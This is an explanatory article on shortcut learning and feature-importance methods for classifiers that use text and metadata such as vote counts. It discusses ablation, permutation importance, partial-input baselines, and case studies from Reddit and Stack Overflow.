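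Text can be harder still to learn because its words matter in combination. Suppose method A is right for version 2 of a programming language and method B is right for version 3. An answer is correct if it pairs method and version properly, but neither alone gives any information about correctness. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) used synthetic data to analyse this kind of rule, called exclusive-or (XOR), alongside a simple shortcut. They proved that a two-layer ReLU network learns the shortcut first, and exponentially fast. If conflict cases, where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, are rare enough, the network gets nearly all of them wrong, even with enough data to learn the XOR rule if there were no shortcut. When conflict cases remain a fixed share of the data, their preliminary evidence suggests that the network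 eventually learns the rule but retains the shortcut.

A classifier that learns to use vote counts first then gets less training signal from the text. With the logistic loss, an example's effect on the weights is proportional to $1/(1+e^m)$, where $m$ is its margin. This factor falls from 0.5 at a margin of 0 to about 0.007 at a margin of 5. Once vote counts give most answers a large margin, those answers contribute almost nothing to learning the text. Answers whose vote counts suggest the wrong label still have a large effect, but there are few of them and the model may be able to memorise them.

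### Real account metadata

Founta, Chatzakou and colleagues (2018), in *A Unified Deep Learning Architecture for Abuse Detection*, offer more direct evidence from social media. They trained networks to detect abusive tweets from the text and from metadata such as the author's follower count and account age. The metadata network converged in 7 to 12 passes through the data when the two were trained separately, while the text network took 25 to 40. The metadata network began by standardising its inputs, so the large raw values of follower counts can't explain the difference.

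When the team trained both parts together, the result was little better than using one alone. On a dataset of racist and sexist tweets, the text network and the combined network both had an AUC of 0.93. Updating the two parts on alternate batches raised the combined network's AUC to 0.96. The team attributes the weaker result to the faster part dominating joint training. *Characterizing and overcoming the greedy nature of learning* proposes a similar idea, the greedy learner hypothesis, that a network with several kinds of input relies mainly on the kind it can learn from fastest.

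The experiments in that 2022 paper covered several datasets and network designs, and *The Illusion of Balanced Multimodal Sentiment Analysis* (2026) still uses the hypothesis to explain why one kind of input dominates joint training.

The abuse study shows that real metadata can be faster to learn than text, but not that the resulting model used a shortcut. The study's test tweets came from the same collections as its training tweets. Its "metadata" also included some content features, such as a tweet's sentiment and number of hashtags, which may have made the metadata part of the network more useful.

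### Why decision trees pick counts

The scale of vote counts can't explain why a decision tree relies on them. A tree sorts answers with a series of tests, such as whether an answer has more than 10 votes. Multiplying every vote count by 100 raises the threshold in that test to 1,000 but doesn't change how the tree sorts the answers.

Trees favour counts for a different reason. Training builds a tree one split at a time, and at each step it tries every column and keeps the split that best separates the classes. A common measure of separation is the drop in Gini impurity, the chance that two answers drawn at random (with replacement) from the same group have different labels.

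Suppose half of 1,000 answers are good, and a vote threshold sorts 90% of each class correctly. The split lowers the impurity from 0.5 to 0.18, a drop of 0.32. Now take a word that appears in 6% of good answers and 4% of poor ones. Splitting on it lowers the impurity by about 0.001. Training favours the vote count because its split lowers the impurity about 300 times as much.

Together, the words could predict quality better than votes do. Suppose 1,000 words each appear in 6% of good answers and 4% of poor ones, another 1,000 have the opposite pattern, and all of them occur independently. A good answer contains on average 60 words of the first kind and 40 of the second, and a poor answer has the reverse. Checking which kind is more common would label about 98% of answers correctly, compared with 90% for votes. But a tree that chooses the best single question at each step never makes that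 comparison. It starts with votes, so a path of ten questions can check at most nine words.

Methods that add up hundreds of trees can combine many more words. They still build each tree greedily, so they tend to use the count first and then use words to correct its errors. On some bot-detection datasets, a tree with a single split is nearly enough to detect the bots.

### Measuring feature strength in language models

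In experiments from 2026, researchers tested which of two text features a language model learns when the two always occur together. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on several such pairs. In one case, every training passage was either Spanish code or English prose. When they then tested the classifier on Spanish prose and English code, it classified the passages by language.

The researchers repeated this for 663 pairs drawn from 37 features and gave each feature a single "strength", like a chess rating. The difference between two strengths predicted which feature would win in 92.4% of pairs left out of the calculation. Language and unusual spelling were among the strongest features, while false statements and harmful advice were among the weakest. Adding counterexamples moved the classifiers toward the weaker feature, and the number of counterexamples mattered more than their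 share of the data.

These results suggest that a correctness classifier could be especially vulnerable, since truth is one of the weaker features. But none of the 37 features was a vote count or a date, and the researchers generated the passages with other language models, so these experiments don't establish how strong a feature "412 upvotes" written above an answer would be. Strength also depended on the training method, as rankings from fully retrained models agreed only partly with those from simple classifiers that read the model's internal activity.

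### Whether generative classifiers escape shortcuts

The classifiers discussed so far are discriminative, meaning they learn the probability of a label given the input. A generative classifier instead learns what good and poor answers each look like, then picks the class under which a new answer would be more probable. It also has to model the text, so it can't stop learning once votes predict the label.

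Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, found that generative classifiers helped avoid shortcuts on five standard image and text datasets. On CivilComments, worst-group accuracy was 61.4% for the generative classifier and 53.3% for an ordinary one, but the generative classifier's overall accuracy was lower, at 79.8% compared with 90.6%. The ordinary model's gradient on majority examples quickly vanished during training, while the generative model's did not.

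Kasa, Raavi and colleagues (2026), in *Generative vs Discriminative?*, reached the opposite conclusion. On synthetic data, a small generative network relied more on the shortcut than a discriminative one of nearly equal size. They also rewrote film reviews so that 90% of positive ones used Gen Z slang and 90% of negative ones used Shakespearean English. When the test reviews broke this link, worst-group accuracy was about 27% for BERT and close to zero for a generative classifier based on GPT-2. On CivilComments, the pretrained versions scored 44.8% and 32.8% respectively.

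The two teams selected their models differently, which may explain part of the disagreement on CivilComments. Li and colleagues chose the version with the best class-balanced accuracy, which gives the rare toxic comments as much weight as the common non-toxic ones. Kasa and colleagues used a weighted score dominated by the non-toxic class. Their smallest generative model had a worst-group accuracy of zero and an overall accuracy of 88.6%, the same as a model that labels every comment non-toxic. That result looks more like a failure to learn the task than reliance on a shortcut.

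The generative method's performance also depends on the data. In a synthetic test by Li and colleagues, the generative method did better when the core feature varied little within each class. When they made that feature four times as variable, the generative method did worse than the discriminative one, both on data like the training data and on conflict cases.

For a forum, the outcome would probably depend on how much evidence the text provides and how well the model captures it. In the example with 2,000 words, a simple generative model would add up the evidence from each word. On average, the words would favour the correct label by about 8.5 units of log-odds, compared with 2.2 for the vote count, so the model would usually follow the text when the two disagreed. Real words don't occur independently, and correctness often depends on how they combine, so the text's advantage could be much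 smaller. Neither team tested generative classifiers on votes, age or follower counts.

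## Removing features and retraining: what the test measures

Ablation tests how much a classifier gains from a feature such as the vote count. Developers delete the feature, retrain the classifier and measure how much worse it performs. Researchers have used this test on many kinds of social data, including vote scores from the programming site Stack Overflow, but the result is easy to misread. A classifier that relies almost entirely on votes may perform just as well after developers delete them and retrain it, because the new version can learn from the text instead.

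### The procedure

An ablation of the vote count on the invented forum would go like this:

1. Choose the metric and divide the answers into training, validation and test sets before training anything. Every version of the model uses the same division.
2. Train the full model, using the validation set to choose settings such as the learning rate and the length of training.
3. Delete the vote count from all three sets, along with every column computed from it, such as an answer's rank in its thread.
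4. Train a new model from scratch on the remaining features, and choose its settings afresh.
5. Repeat the training of both models with different random seeds and, if possible, different divisions of the data.
6. Compare the two models' test scores run by run.

Retuning matters because settings that suit votes and text together may not suit text alone. In the study of abusive tweets described earlier, the text network needed at least twice as many passes through the data as the metadata network. If developers stopped every model at the point where the metadata network converged, the text-only version would be undertrained, and deleting the metadata would seem to hurt performance more than it does.

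Repeating the test matters because scores vary with the random seed and the choice of test answers. In their paper on *xplainfi*, a software package for measuring feature importance, Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026) cite a recommendation to use 25 random splits, each with 90% of the data for training. These splits share most of their training data, so an ordinary t-test treats the results as more independent than they are. A standard correction replaces the factor 1/25 in the variance with 1/25 + 1/9, which nearly doubles the margin of error. Burk and colleagues note that nobody has specifically studied how well this correction works for ablation with retraining.

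T-tests are also unreliable when the deleted feature adds nothing. The models trained with and without the feature then approach the same predictions, so the variance of the difference between them shrinks towards zero and the usual normal approximation fails (Reyero Lobo, Thirion and Neuvial, 2026, *Semi-knockoffs*). This is a problem for a developer who wants to show that votes are useless.

### Leaving a feature out, or leaving it in

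Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, define leave-one-covariate-out importance, or LOCO, as the expected loss of the refitted model minus that of the full model ("covariate" is another word for feature):

$$\text{LOCO}_j = R(\hat f_{-j}) - R(\hat f)$$

Here $\hat f$ is the full model, $\hat f_{-j}$ is the model trained without feature $j$, and $R$ is a model's expected loss, meaning its average loss on new items, where lower is better. If the average loss is 0.40 with votes and 0.46 without them, the LOCO importance of votes is 0.06. For accuracy or AUC, where higher is better, the subtraction is reversed.

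The group version deletes a set of features $S$ instead of a single one:

$$\text{LOGO}_S = R(\hat f_{-S}) - R(\hat f)$$

The inverse operation trains a model on one group $G$ alone and compares it with a model that sees no features and always makes the same prediction, $\hat f_\emptyset$:

$$\text{LOGI}_G = R(\hat f_\emptyset) - R(\hat f_G)$$

If $G$ contains all the metadata, $\hat f_G$ is the metadata-only baseline. (LOGI, for "leave one group in", follows the pattern of LOCI, the name for the single-feature version.)

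With log loss and the best possible models, a LOCO score of zero means the feature adds no information about the label beyond what the other features provide. Real models are imperfect, so a score near zero may mean only that the model failed to use the feature, and a negative score may mean that the extra feature made training harder.

A lower test score after removing a feature and retraining doesn't show that the feature is safe to use. When the test answers come from the same forum as the training data, removing a shortcut lowers the score just as removing a legitimate cue would. The test also doesn't show whether to deploy the reduced model.

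### Changing a feature without retraining

Retraining without a feature measures the information that only that feature carries. It can't show how the original model worked, because it replaces that model with a new one.

In the two-feature example from the previous section, content (±1) and count (±3) both matched the label on every answer, and training gave them weights of 0.1 and 0.3. If developers delete the count and retrain, the new model labels every answer correctly from the content, so the LOCO importance of the count is zero. The importance of the content is also zero, because a model retrained on only the count also labels every answer correctly.

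Suppose the developers keep the original model and shuffle the counts among the test answers. If half the answers are good, half will receive a count with the wrong sign. The model gets all of those answers wrong, so accuracy falls from 100% to 50%. Shuffling the content instead has no effect on accuracy, because a good answer with the wrong content value still scores −0.1 + 0.9 = 0.8. Retraining did not reveal that the original model depended on the count for every decision.

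This method is permutation importance, which the statistician Leo Breiman introduced in 2001:

$$\text{PFI}_j = R_{\pi(j)}(\hat f) - R(\hat f)$$

Here $R_{\pi(j)}$ is the expected loss after shuffling feature $j$, and $\hat f$ is the same trained model in both terms. Burk and colleagues distinguish model importance, which concerns one fixed model, from learner importance, which concerns the models a training method tends to produce. A developer deciding whether to trust a classifier that is already running needs model importance, but retraining is more useful for deciding which columns to collect next year.

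Masking, which sets the feature to one fixed value for every item, also leaves the model unchanged, but the result depends on that value. In the example, a count of 0 leaves only the content's contribution of 0.1 or −0.1, so the model labels every answer correctly and the count seems unnecessary. A mask of −3 makes every answer look unpopular, and accuracy drops to 50%. The same problem arises with real forum data, because zero votes is a meaningful value, not a missing one.

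### Impossible posts

Shuffling can create items that could never exist. Suppose the test set contains a one-minute-old post with no votes and a three-year-old post with 5,000. Shuffling the vote counts may give the 5,000 votes to the new post. A model that uses votes per hour would then compute a rate of 300,000. It has no training examples like this, so its output depends on how it extrapolates, and any resulting error counts towards the importance of votes.

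*Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) argues against permutation mainly because it creates unrealistic combinations of values. For example, if a model includes both sex and pregnancy status, shuffling pregnancy status tests the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women.

They measured the effect with simulated data in which ten features had known weights. Two features had a correlation of 0.9 with each other and the same weight as three independent features, so all five should have ranked equally. With random forests (averages of many decision trees) and neural networks, permutation ranked the correlated pair above the other three, and often above a feature with 1.2 times the weight. With a linear model, it ranked the features correctly. The problem therefore requires both correlated features and a flexible model, and most classifiers trained on social data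 have both.

Permutation importance can be positive even for features unrelated to the label. Ewald and colleagues give the example of two identical columns, both unrelated to the label, and a model that predicts the first minus the second. The columns cancel, so the prediction is always zero. Shuffling one column stops them from canceling and raises the expected squared error from 1 to 3. A linear model that the team trained on simulated data had almost this pattern, with weights of 0.36 and −0.36 on two nearly identical columns.

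Hooker and Mentch recommend retraining the classifier, or replacing each value with one that is plausible given the item's other features. For a one-minute-old post, the replacement vote count would come from other very new posts. The alternatives they tried gave similar feature rankings in their simulations. All of them take more work than shuffling the values, because they require either training another classifier or modelling how the features depend on one another.

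In 2026, researchers proposed several better ways to choose plausible values. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) describes one that converts each feature to a bell-curve scale, predicts it from the other features, shuffles only the prediction errors and converts the results back. In a regression model of Boston house prices, ordinary permutation gave a zoning feature an importance of about 220, more than twice the variance of the prices. The new method gave it an importance of 0.72.

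Some of their proposals worked less well. A second method, which generates artificial copies of the features, still gave the zoning feature a score of 54. An index based on small local changes remained unreliable in the simulated example. The distortion from ordinary permutation also depended on the model, and was much smaller for a random forest trained on the same houses.

Wang, Katta and colleagues (2026), in *LUCID*, estimate the whole range of plausible values for each item, then measure how much the prediction changes across it. Let $g$ be the model, $z$ the item's real vote count, $Z'$ a plausible replacement and $x$ its other features. With squared error, the item's score is

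$$\text{Var}[g(Z',x)] + \left(g(z,x) - \mathbb{E}[g(Z',x)]\right)^2.$$

Suppose a model gives an answer with 40 votes a 0.9 probability of being good. With other plausible vote counts, it would give 0.5 or 0.7, equally often. The variance is 0.01 and the squared distance from the average of 0.6 is 0.09, so the score is 0.10. The squared distance is also the answer's own LOCO score, provided that the reduced model is the best possible approximation of the full one. Wang and colleagues can therefore estimate the LOCO score without retraining the classifier.

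*Semi-knockoffs* describes a significance test for a model that is already trained. The test replaces the vote count in two ways, once using a prediction from the other features and once using a prediction from those features and the label. It then checks whether one replacement systematically gives the model a larger loss than the other. If votes carry no information about the label beyond what the other features provide, the label doesn't help predict votes, so neither loss should be systematically larger. Unlike many earlier tests, this one doesn't need data that the model wasn't trained on.

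These repairs can miss shortcuts. In the two-feature example, the content value determines the count exactly, so the only plausible replacement for a count of +3 is +3. The count therefore scores zero, as it did with retraining, even though the model depends on it for every decision. Conditioning on all the other features excludes cases where content and count conflict, such as a poor answer with many votes, and those cases would expose the shortcut.

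Analysts can compromise by conditioning on only some features. Ewald and colleagues describe a general version, relative feature importance, in which the analyst chooses which relationships to preserve. On the forum, developers could swap vote counts only between answers of about the same age. This would rule out a one-minute-old post with 5,000 votes, but would still give some poor answers many votes and some good answers few.

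### Random Acts of Pizza

Random Acts of Pizza is a Reddit community where people ask strangers to buy them a pizza. In *How to Ask for a Favor*, Althoff, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Jurafsky (2014) tried to predict which requests would succeed. Everyone asked for the same thing, which removed one large source of variation. The team used 5,728 requests from people who had asked only once, and 24.6% of those requests succeeded.

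They divided the features into three groups. The nine text features covered the request's length, whether it included an image, expressions of gratitude, promises to repay the favour to someone else, and words associated with five kinds of story, such as losing a job or wanting food for a party. The social features were karma, Reddit's running total of a user's upvotes minus downvotes, and whether the person had posted in the community before. The temporal features were the community's age at the time of the request and whether the request came in the first half of the month.

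The team trained a logistic regression on different combinations and tested each on the 30% of requests they had set aside:

| Features | AUC | Gain over chance |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.625 | 0.125 |
| Temporal | 0.579 | 0.079 |
| Social | 0.576 | 0.076 |
| Temporal and social | 0.638 | 0.138 |
| All three | 0.669 | 0.169 |

The model with temporal and social features is a metadata-only baseline. It did slightly better than the text model and achieved about 82% of the full model's gain over chance. Removing the text from the full model lowered its score by 0.031, and removing the metadata lowered it by 0.044.

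These figures depend on how much the text features captured. Counts of individual words predicted no better than the nine text features, and adding the word counts to the full model raised its AUC only to 0.672. But the study dates from 2014, and a current language model might extract considerably more predictive information from the same requests.

The three separate gains add up to 0.280, but the full model gained only 0.169. AUC gains don't add even when the groups share no information, because AUC can't exceed 1 and each further improvement is harder to achieve. The 0.111 difference therefore doesn't measure how much information the groups share.

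A fairer comparison assumes that the two models' scores are independent within each class and follow bell curves of equal width. The best combination then has an AUC of

$$\text{AUC}_{1+2} = \Phi\left(\sqrt{z_1^2 + z_2^2}\right), \qquad z_i = \Phi^{-1}(\text{AUC}_i),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For metadata at 0.638 and text at 0.625, this gives 0.683. The actual figure was 0.669, so the two may overlap a little. The gap of 0.014 is about the size of the sampling error in a single AUC on a test set this small, so it is weak evidence.

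The same formula gives 0.609 for temporal and social features together, but the actual result was 0.638, so the two groups seem to complement each other. For example, if people who asked later tended to have more karma, the decline in success rate over time would partly hide the benefit of karma in a model that didn't include the date.

To avoid leakage, the team rebuilt each person's karma from the history of their posts and comments up to the time of the request, because Reddit publishes only a user's current karma, which includes points earned afterward. They also left out replies and later edits, although including them would probably have improved the results. A small amount of later information may remain, because a post's public score doesn't show when each vote was cast.

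Community age is a bigger concern for anyone using the model. The success rate fell from 36.6% in the first tenth of requests to 16.9% in the last, mainly because requests grew faster than the supply of pizzas. The training and test sets had the same average success rate, so the team can't have split the data by date. Many of the pairs used to calculate the AUC therefore compare an early request with a late one, and a model can rank these fairly well from the date alone.

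The study didn't test the model on later requests, so we can only infer how it would perform on them. All the requests in a future week would have nearly the same community age, so that feature could hardly help rank them, and most of the temporal group's gain would probably disappear. The half-month effect might survive because it recurs, but it was small, at 26.4% against 23.0%.

The predicted probabilities could also be wrong. In the team's regression, each successive tenth of the requests multiplied the odds of success by about 0.88. Extending that trend over as many requests again would lower the predicted success rate from 16.9% to about 5%, whether or not donors had become that scarce. A rule based on community age would reflect a real trend in the community's first three years, but that trend may not continue.

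### Features that hide each other

Althoff and colleagues also recorded the age of each account. It correlated with karma at 0.75, since people who have used Reddit longer have had more time to collect points. The team therefore kept only karma in the regression, so the regression can't show whether donors were responding to karma itself or to signs of an established account.

If both features had been in the model, each might have looked unimportant in an ablation, because the other could partly replace it. Hooker and Mentch show that dropping a feature from a linear model increases the squared error by approximately the feature's squared weight times the part of its variance that the other features can't predict. Suppose a target is the sum of two features plus noise, and each feature has a variance of 1. If their correlation is 0.75, dropping either one increases the squared error by 1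 − 0.75² = 0.44. Dropping both increases it by 3.5, four times the sum of the separate increases. If the correlation is 0.99, dropping either one increases the error by only 0.02, while dropping both increases it by almost 4.

Permuting one feature in the fixed model would give a score of 2 in both cases. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) points out more generally that permutation importance need not fall to zero as two features become perfectly correlated. The permutation score correctly shows that the model uses the feature, but not that another feature could replace it.

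An ablation that has little effect can be hard to interpret. For example, in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Detect Influence Campaigns in Social Media*, Luceri, Boniardi and Ferrara (2023) fine-tuned the language model Llama 2 to identify Twitter accounts driving political influence campaigns. They gave it four kinds of information as text: whom each account retweeted, how central it was in the retweet network, a score based on its tweets, and its hashtags, links and mentions. (They call the last group "metadata", but these are content features in the sense used here.) Removing any one group changed performance very little.

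Redundancy would explain this result, since the remaining groups could make up for the missing one. But models trained on a single group generally did better than the combined model. The hashtags, links and mentions alone gave an average AUC of 0.91 across the four campaigns. Luceri and colleagues suspect that the groups interfered with one another when combined. If the full model used its inputs poorly, removing a group might change little even if that group contained unique information. The ablation alone can't distinguish these explanations, but the single-group results suggest that redundancy wasn't the only cause.

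Hooker and Mentch consider removing features in pairs and retraining the most reliable check for redundancy. Little, Zheng and Allen (2025), in *iLOCO*, turn this into a single number. If $\Delta_j$ and $\Delta_k$ are the costs of removing each feature and $\Delta_{j,k}$ is the cost of removing both, the score is

$$\text{iLOCO}_{j,k} = \Delta_j + \Delta_k - \Delta_{j,k}.$$

For the two features with a correlation of 0.75, the score is 0.44 + 0.44 − 3.5, or about −2.6. A strongly negative score means two important features can substitute for each other. A positive score means the features work in combination. In the earlier example, an answer was correct only if it paired the right method with the right version of a programming language. Removing either fact reduces accuracy from 100% to 50%, and removing both lowers it no further, so the score is 50 + 50 − 50 = 50 points.

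Testing every pair of 20 features means training 190 new models. Little and colleagues reduce this work by training many small models on random subsets of the rows and columns, so that models without any given pair already exist. This still doesn't handle three near-copies, such as an answer's votes, rank and number of views, because removing any two leaves the third. On a forum, it would usually be simpler to remove all the features that depend on popularity, then all those that depend on time, and then both groups together.

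### What a metadata-only baseline can show

A metadata-only baseline is a type of partial-input baseline, a model trained on only part of each example to test whether that part is enough to predict the label. Researchers have debated how to interpret these baselines, mostly using datasets for natural language inference, where a model decides whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither. The hypothesis alone should not be enough to predict the answer.

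In SNLI, a large dataset written by crowdworkers, the hypothesis alone is often enough to predict the label. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, report that BERT reached 70.1% accuracy using only the hypothesis, compared with 88.3% using both sentences. Random guessing among the three labels would score about 33%. To build a partial-input baseline, developers remove the other inputs from both the training and test sets and train a new model from scratch. Feeding blanks to a model trained on the full input is a form of masking instead.

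Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested whether the full model ignores the premise too, as a score like 70.1% might suggest. They chose examples that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-matching model had labelled correctly, then rewrote the premise by hand so that the correct label changed and the hypothesis stayed the same. For example, they changed a girl walking an ox through a green field to a girl riding one through the Sahara, which made the hypothesis "she is riding her ox in a desert" true instead of false. They made 600 such edits, half to SNLI and half to a related dataset.

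A model that ignored the edited sentences would have got these examples wrong. The language model RoBERTa, trained on the ordinary data, was right about three quarters of the time on both halves, so it used the premise even though the training data often made this unnecessary. Accuracy was 90% when the edit changed a contradiction to an implication, but only 42% when it changed a neutral pair to an implication. Overall accuracy on the edited SNLI examples was about 73%, compared with 91% on the ordinary test set, so the shortcut probably still had some influence.

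A high score from a model trained only on the forum's metadata would show that a model could do well without the text, but not that a model given both ignores the text. To check, developers could break the code in a good answer with many votes and leave the votes unchanged. If the model still labels the answer good, it is probably following the votes or has failed to notice the error. Restoring the code and reducing the votes would help show which.

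Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, also question whether success with partial input is always a fault. They gave 12 language models the answer options from multiple-choice tests without the questions. All of them beat random guessing, and GPT-5 scored 55.7% on a set of school science questions. In the written reasoning of three models, some answers came from superficial cues, such as picking the odd number out. More often, the models recalled relevant facts, eliminated false statements or worked out what the question must have been. On the science set, a model's guess at the question matched the real one 83% of the time when its answer was right, compared with 9% when its answer was wrong.

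Written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its answer, although these examples passed several checks. The argument also applies less well to votes. A knowledgeable reader can use the facts in answer options, but can't work out from a count of 40 whether a piece of code runs. A metadata-only model that succeeds must be relying on a link between votes and correctness.

A dataset can contain a shortcut even when models given partial input score low. Feng and colleagues showed this by adding code words to the premise and hypothesis of each SNLI example. Only the two words together identified the label, so a model given one sentence couldn't use the code, but a model given both could label every example perfectly without understanding either sentence.

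They found a milder version in the real data. Adding just the last noun of the premise to the hypothesis raised accuracy from 70.1% to 74.6%, so the model solved about 15% of the examples that the hypothesis-only version had gotten wrong. In one case, the added noun was "camera" and the hypothesis was that a boy was crying. People smile at cameras in many training examples, so the word helped the model choose "contradiction" without the rest of the premise.

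A low score may also reflect a weak baseline model. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports that DeBERTa, a relatively small language model, learned to pick correct answers from the options alone on several popular tests. It failed to do so on tests with ten options per question, including MMLU Pro. But the paper gives examples of MMLU Pro questions where the options alone reveal the answer, so DeBERTa's failure doesn't mean the test is free of shortcuts.

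Votes and text can combine in the same way as the code words. Suppose good answers about a popular programming language get 40 votes and poor ones get 20, while good answers about a rare language get 20 and poor ones get 10. If all four groups are the same size, votes alone give 75% accuracy, because an answer with 20 votes could be either good or poor. The name of the language alone gives 50%. A model with both can label every answer correctly, so its developers would see accuracy rise from 75% to 100% when they added the text. They might think the model had learned to judge the answers, even though the only word it needed from the text was the name of the language.

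## Predicting accepted answers: removing vote scores and reading the errors

On Stack Overflow, the person who asks a question can mark one reply as the accepted answer. Calefato, Lanubile and Novielli (2019), in *An empirical assessment of best-answer prediction models in technical Q&A sites*, trained models to predict that choice, then removed the vote scores to test whether the models were just picking the top-voted answer. Without the scores, the models did worse but stayed well above chance. The models still had other metadata, though, and none of their text features measured whether an answer was correct.

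The team wanted to help people reading unresolved questions. About half of Stack Overflow's questions had no accepted answer, and roughly 4.7 million of those had at least one reply. Votes were an imperfect guide to these replies because earlier answers had more time to collect them.

### The data and the models

The data came from a copy of the site released in February 2016. The team used 507,000 questions with 1.37 million answers, of which about 279,000 (20%) were accepted. It labeled every other answer as not accepted, even if the question was unresolved. It compared classifiers on about 341,000 of the answers and kept the rest for later tests.

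Seven of the 12 basic features described the form of the text, such as its length, its average sentence length and whether it contained a link. Two estimated readability. The other three were metadata, namely the answer's score (upvotes minus downvotes), how long after the question it was posted, and the number of answers in the thread. For ten of the features, the team also added the answer's rank within its thread, such as fastest or second-longest, for a total of 22 features.

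These features couldn't capture what an answer advised, so changing "use this setting" to "avoid this setting" would barely alter any of them. The team also discarded the code in the answers, because the other sites in the study mixed code with ordinary text. They left out author reputation too, which older forums often lacked.

They tuned 26 classifiers and tested them with cross-validation, repeatedly training each one on 90% of the data and testing it on the remaining 10%. Average AUC ranged from 0.59 to 0.91. The four best classifiers averaged 0.90 to 0.91, and their best runs reached 0.93 to 0.94.

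The team ranked the features with Boruta, which computes permutation importance in a random forest and divides the average loss of accuracy by its standard deviation. An answer's score rank came first at 134.8, followed by its raw score at 118.2 and the rank of its delay at 75.0. The presence of a link came last at 0.02. Because of the division, these numbers measure how consistently a feature helped more than how much accuracy it added.

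### Deleting the scores

The team then removed the score and the score rank and rebuilt the four best models. Their AUC fell from between 0.93 and 0.94 to between 0.81 and 0.82. The paper describes this as a fall of about 13%, relative to the original AUC (0.12 out of 0.94). Measured from the chance level of 0.5, the models lost about 27% of their advantage over chance. The original AUCs of 0.93 to 0.94 also match the best runs in the earlier comparison. Against the averages, the fall was only about 0.09.

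The rebuilt models had no vote scores, so they could not have been choosing the top-voted answer. But they still had the delay, its rank and the number of answers. *Knowledge fixation and accretion* (2014), an analysis of the full Stack Overflow data, found that the timing of answers predicted acceptance as strongly as their structural features did.

The text features may also have predicted acceptance without revealing much about quality. In one set of questions examined in *Gender Disparities in StackOverflow's Community-Based Question Answering* (2026), the accepted answer was the longest 63% of the time. Accepted answers averaged 1,160 characters and the others 754. A model that favoured long, prompt answers could therefore do fairly well without being able to tell working advice from bad advice.

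The number of answers in a thread can raise the AUC without helping a model choose between them. Suppose 100 resolved threads have two answers each and another 100 have five. An answer has a one in two chance of being accepted in the short threads and a one in five chance in the long ones. A model that gives every answer in a short thread the same score, and every answer in a long thread the same lower score, has an AUC of 0.65, counting ties as half. But it can't help a reader choose between the answers in a thread. Ranks carry some of the same information, because an answer that ranks seventh for length must be in a thread with at least seven answers.

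More recent work uses language models that read the text of the answers. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) includes accepted answers from Stack Overflow among its 42 prediction tasks. Deleting metadata columns still leaves traces of the metadata in the text. For example, an answer that begins "as others have said" was probably not the first. Spangher and colleagues therefore check whether each measure they compute from the text reflects something outside it, such as the time of day when the author posted.

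### Votes cast after acceptance

The full models also had a leakage problem, because their scores included votes cast after the asker had accepted an answer. *The Influence of Code Comments on the Perceived Helpfulness of Stack Overflow* (2025) describes a study by Gantayat and colleagues, who found that acceptance led people to vote for the accepted answer over alternatives whose scores had been similar or higher. *The Myopia of Crowds* (2016) reports the same tendency across Stack Exchange, the network that includes Stack Overflow, especially in threads with many answers.

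Calefato and colleagues used total vote scores, which include votes that an accepted answer received after acceptance. *Counterfactual Voting Adjustment for Quality Assessment and Fairer Voting in Online Platforms* (2025) removes all of those votes. The unresolved questions that Calefato and colleagues wanted to help with have no such votes, so the 0.12 difference probably overstates how useful scores would be there.

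The team also ran a test in date order, training on posts from 2008, testing on the next three weeks of answers, then moving forward two weeks at a time until January 2016. The best model's average AUC was 0.91, the same as with random splits. But the vote scores came from the 2016 copy, so an answer from 2009 had about seven years of votes when it was tested. Performance strayed from the average only in the last few periods. The team attributes this to recent questions having had less time to receive answers, but those answers had also had less time to receive votes.

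### Corner cases and misclassified answers

Next, the team tested cases where votes can't separate the answers by setting every score to zero, then to the median, and repeating the evaluation each time. The AUC stayed within about 0.01 of the result from deleting the scores. This was almost inevitable, because a model can't learn anything from a column with the same value in every row. The test also doesn't show how the models would handle real threads without votes, which may have had fewer readers or weaker answers.

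In a third, more informative test, the team kept only the roughly 8,000 threads with a single answer, and the AUC fell to about 0.70. In these threads every rank and the number of answers are 1, so only the raw features, including the score, can distinguish them. The task is also different, since the model has to predict whether the asker accepted the only answer. The lower AUC suggests that much of the full models' performance came from comparisons within a thread or from the thread's size.

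The team also read a random sample of 380 answers, looking for ones that the four best classifiers had labelled correctly and the four worst had not. Many of these came from threads where the accepted answer wasn't the first one posted. In one thread about formatting dates, most of the models chose the first reply over the accepted one. Far fewer errors involved votes. In one that did, from a thread about memory allocation, the weak models typically chose an answer with 4 upvotes over the accepted answer, which had 1. Classifiers in the middle of the ranking made these errors less often.

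Reading the errors drew the team's attention to delay, which the ablation had not removed. It provides weaker evidence about the best models, because the team was looking for answers those models got right. The paper also doesn't report how often the accepted answer was the fastest among the correct predictions, so it is hard to know how unusual the errors were.

### Tests on four other sites

The two best models, both of which add up many small decision trees, then faced answers from four other sites. DocuSign and Dwolla were old support forums for software developers. The other two were the programming section of Yahoo Answers and a forum for users of SAP's business software. Two of the researchers labelled the Dwolla answers by hand, because that forum had no way to mark a solution. For comparison, the team also trained models on each site's own data. The ranges below cover the two models:

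| Site | Answers | Accepted | AUC, trained on Stack Overflow | AUC, trained on the same site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DocuSign | 4,750 | 10% | 0.67–0.73 | 0.74–0.75 |
| Dwolla | 375 | 13% | 0.70–0.72 | 0.83 |
| Yahoo Answers | 104,746 | 28% | 0.71–0.74 | 0.96–0.97 |
| SAP | 141,692 | 7% | 0.68–0.71 | 0.77–0.78 |

The models from Stack Overflow lost 0.20 or more of their AUC but remained above chance on every site. Calefato and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between them and the models trained on each site, but the test compared only four sites, too few to reach the usual threshold of 0.05. Even when all four differences go the same way, as they did here, the exact two-sided p-value is 0.125. The paper doesn't identify the cause of the large gap on Yahoo Answers.

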